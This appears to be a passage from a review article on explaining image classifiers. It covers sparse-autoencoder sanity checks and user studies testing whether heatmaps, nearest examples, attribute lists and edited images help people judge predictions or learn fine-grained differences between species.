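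Another kind of control keeps the regions and randomises the patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this control, mainly with language models, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with dictionaries of random patterns and let each pattern move only a limited distance during training. These dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how easily the patterns could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single patterns predicted known concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

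However, the limit was fairly loose, so the dictionaries were only partly random. Each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction. That is large in a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared examples from random and trained dictionaries for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and did not always find a sharp difference.

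They also built artificial data from 3,200 known patterns. In the more realistic of two versions, four kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Sharma's dictionary accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the aircraft data, so it preserved the information, but the artificial data show that a dictionary can account for much of the variation with the wrong patterns.

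An older study made the comparison with other images part of the search itself. Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, looked for patches that recur in one image collection $\mathcal{D}$ but are rare in a collection $\mathcal{N}$ of 6,000 random photographs from the internet. They trained a detector for each group of similar patches and scored it by

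$$\text{discriminativeness} = \frac{\text{detections in } \mathcal{D}}{\text{detections in } \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{N}}$$

A detector that responds 90 times in $\mathcal{D}$ and 10 times in $\mathcal{N}$ scores 0.9. Some of the best patches were parts, such as horses' legs and muzzles, while others were whole objects, such as plates, or pieces without an obvious name, such as the corner of a train. Singh and colleagues show that patterns can be both recurrent and unusual without being parts, although they did not start from a classifier's heatmaps.

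Beattie and colleagues went further and compared closely related classes. They looked for differences between subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic each other. For every pattern in the dictionary, they took its highest activation in each photograph and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

The fraction $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the probability that a random photograph of one subspecies has a higher value than a random photograph of the other. A selectivity of 1 means the pattern separates the two subspecies perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

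The patterns near the top of the ranking included traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. This supports the method, since ranking 16,384 patterns can produce false discoveries. With only five photographs of each subspecies, about 130 patterns unrelated to subspecies would separate them perfectly by chance, while with 20 of each, we would expect none. The search covered all patches, so we don't know whether a heatmap for either subspecies would have highlighted the same traits.

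## Whether highlighted regions help people tell classes apart

If highlighted regions show what is distinctive about a class, people who see them should get better at recognizing the class or at spotting a classifier's mistakes. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) test whether an explanation teaches people by measuring how well they perform afterwards without help, and whether it helps them judge when to rely on the AI by measuring how accurate the person and the AI are together. For both tests, they recommend including a group that gets no explanation.

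### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested the second benefit in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*. They recruited 320 members of the public online, showed them photographs with the label and confidence that a ResNet-34 had given each one, and asked whether the label was correct. About half the participants judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the predicted class and three example photographs.

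One group got no further help. Three groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, the mask search with a fixed area (extremal perturbation), or a salient object detector that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the test image in the network's internal representation.

| Support | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
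| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest examples did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the salient object detector, and results for the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people shown the nearest examples or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. People shown Grad-CAM did slightly worse, but not significantly so.

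These averages come from an unusual mix of images. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and the rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to make the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds, because the participants accepted too many wrong breeds.

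Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on a realistic mix of images by leaving out the adversarial ones and weighting the others by how often they occur. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People shown only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the rule reached 81.1%. People shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule, but people shown the nearest examples reached 82.9%, the best result.

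So for dogs, the nearest examples were among the worst kinds of support on one mix of images and the best on the other. This is probably because people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except for those with the salient object detector. Accepting more labels lowers accuracy when two thirds of them are wrong and raises it when most are right. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy by making people more trusting, even if they haven't learned to see any difference between the classes.

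On ordinary ImageNet photographs, all three kinds of heatmap beat the confidence rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the one made without using the classifier. Drawing attention to the main object may have been enough to produce this gain, so it isn't good evidence for attribution either.

### Why dog breeds are harder

Most people know what a teapot looks like, so they can check the label themselves once a heatmap directs them to the right object, but few know how a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Gordon setter. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the heatmaps often marked a large area of the dog's body without singling out a feature. The nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one.

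The same problem would arise with two species of zebra. Grévy's zebra has narrower stripes than the plains zebra. A heatmap that highlights the flank of each would correctly show a novice where to look, but not that the width of the stripes matters.

Familiarity with the methods didn't seem to solve the problem. In a follow-up on ImageNet with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used nearest examples.

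Heatmaps that covered the object well did not help much either. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on each image with three common measures of how well a heatmap matches a box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for dog breeds were close to zero.

A map unrelated to the classifier can also hurt people's performance. *Sparks of Explainability* describes experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Some trained with explanations, some with a map of visual salience, and some with neither. The salience maps made people worse at predicting the decisions than having no map. This is consistent with the result for the salient object detector because the tasks differ. People can judge whether a photograph shows a teapot without knowing how the network works, but to predict the network's mistakes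 they need to know what it relies on.

### Recognizing the class from the region alone

A more direct test is to hide everything outside the highlighted region and ask people what the object is. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) did this in *MorphoSHAP* with 43 people and 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Their method divides an image into connected bright and dark shapes and estimates a Shapley value for each. For every photograph, they revealed either the most important shape or an area of the same size chosen by one of three other methods. Participants picked one of four classes or "not sure".

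Participants answered correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods based on Shapley values. The study collected 976 answers, roughly 240 per method, so the gap between the first two could easily be due to chance.

The highlighted regions contained enough for people to recognize many objects, but the test was easy. The options included broad categories, such as "Schipperke (Dog)", so someone who could see a dog might not need to know the breed. MorphoSHAP's shapes can also cover more than half of an image, and an area that large often shows most of the object whichever method picks it. Without a group that saw random areas of the same size, we can't tell how much the highlighting helped.

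Prabhakaran and colleagues then revealed the whole photograph and its label, and asked which heatmap gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. People chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%, although they had recognized objects at least as well with Grad-CAM. Preference is therefore a poor substitute for a test of recognition. Some studies, such as *AIM* (2025), measure only preference. In that study, 107 people compared Grad-CAM maps from two networks and chose those of the network the paper proposed 70.7% of the time, possibly because those maps covered the object neatly.

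*ProDG* (2026) tested explanations made of typical parts. Participants saw two sets of parts, one from the classes the network considered most likely and one from random classes, and chose the set that better matched the photograph. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet but less well on CUB, which contains 200 bird species. Here too, participants found similar species harder, although a random bird species often looks quite different from the one in the photograph.

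### Naming the features

A heatmap shows where to look, and a list of attributes such as "striped chest" also names what to look for. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such lists on 342 people who had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The lists came from a concept bottleneck model, which first detects named attributes in a photograph and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. Each participant classified ten photographs, eight of which the model classified correctly.

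| Support | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Predicted species and six attributes | 82% |
| The same, with attributes that people could correct | 83% |

Both groups that saw attributes did significantly better than the group without support, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted species. Most of the gain may therefore have come from following the model's predictions, which were right 80% of the time.

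About a third of the people who could correct the attributes never did so. With them excluded, the group's accuracy was 86%, only just significantly better than 79% ($p = 0.049$). The people who made corrections may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel study with fraudulent emails.

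Explanations had only a small benefit over a label alone, even though the conditions favoured them. The researchers had picked six attributes that predict one species or the other, and used only photographs in which all six were visible.

### Teaching novices with altered images

To show that people have learned a difference, researchers have to test them after removing the explanation. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, using monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look very similar. Their method turns a photograph of one species into the most similar possible image of the other, so a learner can see what changes.

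It starts with CLIP, which represents each image as a list of numbers $E(x)$. The method averages these lists over each class, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the representation $c$ of a particular photograph:

$$\Delta c = \overline{E(x)}_{\text{viceroy}} - \overline{E(x)}_{\text{monarch}}, \qquad \hat c = c + \omega\, \Delta c$$

The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the change. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then generates the image described by $\hat c$. It starts from noise that it could also turn into the original photograph, so the rest of the scene stays similar.

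Like the pattern of a linear classifier, $\Delta c$ is one class average minus the other, so suppressors should mostly cancel out.

Thirty volunteers, none of whom knew the subject, were divided into three groups of ten and studied for three minutes. One group saw labelled photographs. The other two saw labelled photographs for one minute, then videos of photographs changing from one class to the other, made by DIFFusion for one group and by the best competing method for the other. Everyone then classified 50 new images. Chiquier and colleagues also ran the experiment with simulated images of two types of black hole.

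The photographs-only group averaged 61.6% on butterflies, and the DIFFusion group averaged 87.8%. The group shown the competing method's edits reached only 62.8%, although those edits had changed a test classifier's answer for every butterfly. An edit can therefore change a classifier's answer without showing people a difference they can use.

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, taught people to recognize four similar moth species. They altered the training photographs by searching for a small change $\delta$ that raises the score of the correct class $u$ above the average score of the other classes:

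$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \left[ S_u(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{c \ne u} S_c(x+\delta) \right]$$

Here $C$ is the set of classes and $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the change. The edits were guided by gradients from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because Shah and colleagues had found that gradients from such networks are better evidence of the class. In one species, the edits enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Learners classified 128 photographs with feedback, and the edits became weaker as the learners progressed. The test used 40 unaltered photographs.

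The table shows the results for both methods, including a second task from Talbot and colleagues with images of skin lesions.

| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training images | With altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, DIFFusion | 50% | 61.6% | 87.8% |
| Black holes, DIFFusion | 50% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| Moths, edits only | 25% | 47% | 58% |
| Skin lesions, edits only | 25% | 38% | 45% |

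Novices can thus learn differences that a network has helped make visible. But neither experiment tested heatmaps. Talbot and colleagues also got a similar gain on moths, again to 58%, by showing unaltered photographs that were easier for the network to classify. The edits may therefore help partly by making images easier to classify in general.

However, increasing contrast was not enough to make animals easier to recognize. In another experiment, Talbot and colleagues showed people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to as much as 84% on edited ones. Three standard tools for improving lighting and contrast had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more than those edits did.

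People may also learn differences between the photographs this way, instead of differences between the species. When Chiquier and colleagues turned images of a grass from dry regions into images of one from humid regions, the background changed more than the plant, so someone who studied those images could learn to recognize the habitat.

Showing people where to look can sometimes help too. Talbot and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which other researchers drew boxes around regions that experts looked at and novices didn't. With the boxes, people were better at matching a bird or flower to one of five species. Talbot and colleagues also mention an earlier teaching system, EXPLAIN, which showed learners CAM heatmaps along with the correct answer. The boxes were based on where experts looked, though, so this result doesn't show that a network's heatmap would mark equally useful regions.

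### Which regions people need

Researchers can also find out which parts of an image people use without the help of a classifier. In a technique called Bubbles, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, people see a picture through a few small, randomly placed holes. Over many trials, researchers work out which visible areas lead to correct answers. These areas differed for the same faces depending on whether people judged identity, sex or expression. So for people, as for networks, the useful regions depend on which classes are being compared. RISE, one of the methods in the FunnyBirds tests, applies a similar procedure to a network.

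Another approach uses minimal images, which *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) defines as patches that people recognize reliably, but no longer recognize if the size or resolution is reduced any further. The change is usually abrupt. Researchers can compare a minimal image with a slightly reduced version that people can't recognize to identify the component whose loss made the difference. People also consistently pointed out several parts within minimal images, so the fragments they need for recognition contain nameable parts.

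Networks show similar but larger abrupt changes. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) found many cases where a network classified one region correctly and another incorrectly, although the two differed by only one row or column of pixels. These regions were often larger than the average minimal image for people.

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020), a network was trained to find the smallest patches that a network needs, and people usually couldn't recognize the small patches it chose. Carter and colleagues' participants also had difficulty recognizing small pixel subsets. So a heatmap could highlight exactly what the network needs and still not help someone learn the class.

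### How far people and networks agree

Researchers built ClickMe, an online game that collects maps of the features people consider important in photographs, to compare networks with people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that different people's maps were highly consistent, and that the marked features helped people recognize objects more than visually salient ones did. The network that best matched people's maps, an adversarially trained ResNet50, accounted for about half of the variance in them. As networks became more accurate than people, the features they used became less like the ones people use.

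*AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a comparison of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays. All seven located disease poorly compared with a human expert, though Grad-CAM did best.

As with the bird attributes, low overlap may mean that the map is wrong or that the network relies on something else.

### When a map doesn't help

If a heatmap doesn't help people tell two species apart, researchers can first edit the highlighted region to check that the classifier relies on it. If it does, they can then test whether people can see the cue by cutting out the highlighted regions, enlarging them and training people with feedback to sort them by species. If another network can sort the same crops but trained people can't, the regions probably contain a difference that people can't see.

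If people can learn to sort the crops, the problem may be how the regions are displayed. A coarse heatmap can cover a whole wing when only one bar on it matters, and a red overlay can hide the colour a learner needs to see. Outlining the region, placing it beside the same part of the other species, or exaggerating the difference might work better.

Researchers could test whether highlights help people tell classes apart by training novices on photographs of Grévy's and plains zebras. One group would see photographs with the regions from a network's heatmap highlighted, another would see equally large regions highlighted elsewhere on the same animals, and a third would see no highlights. All three groups would then classify new, unmarked photographs. If the first group did best, the heatmap would have helped people learn differences between the species, whether or not the network relied on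 the same differences.
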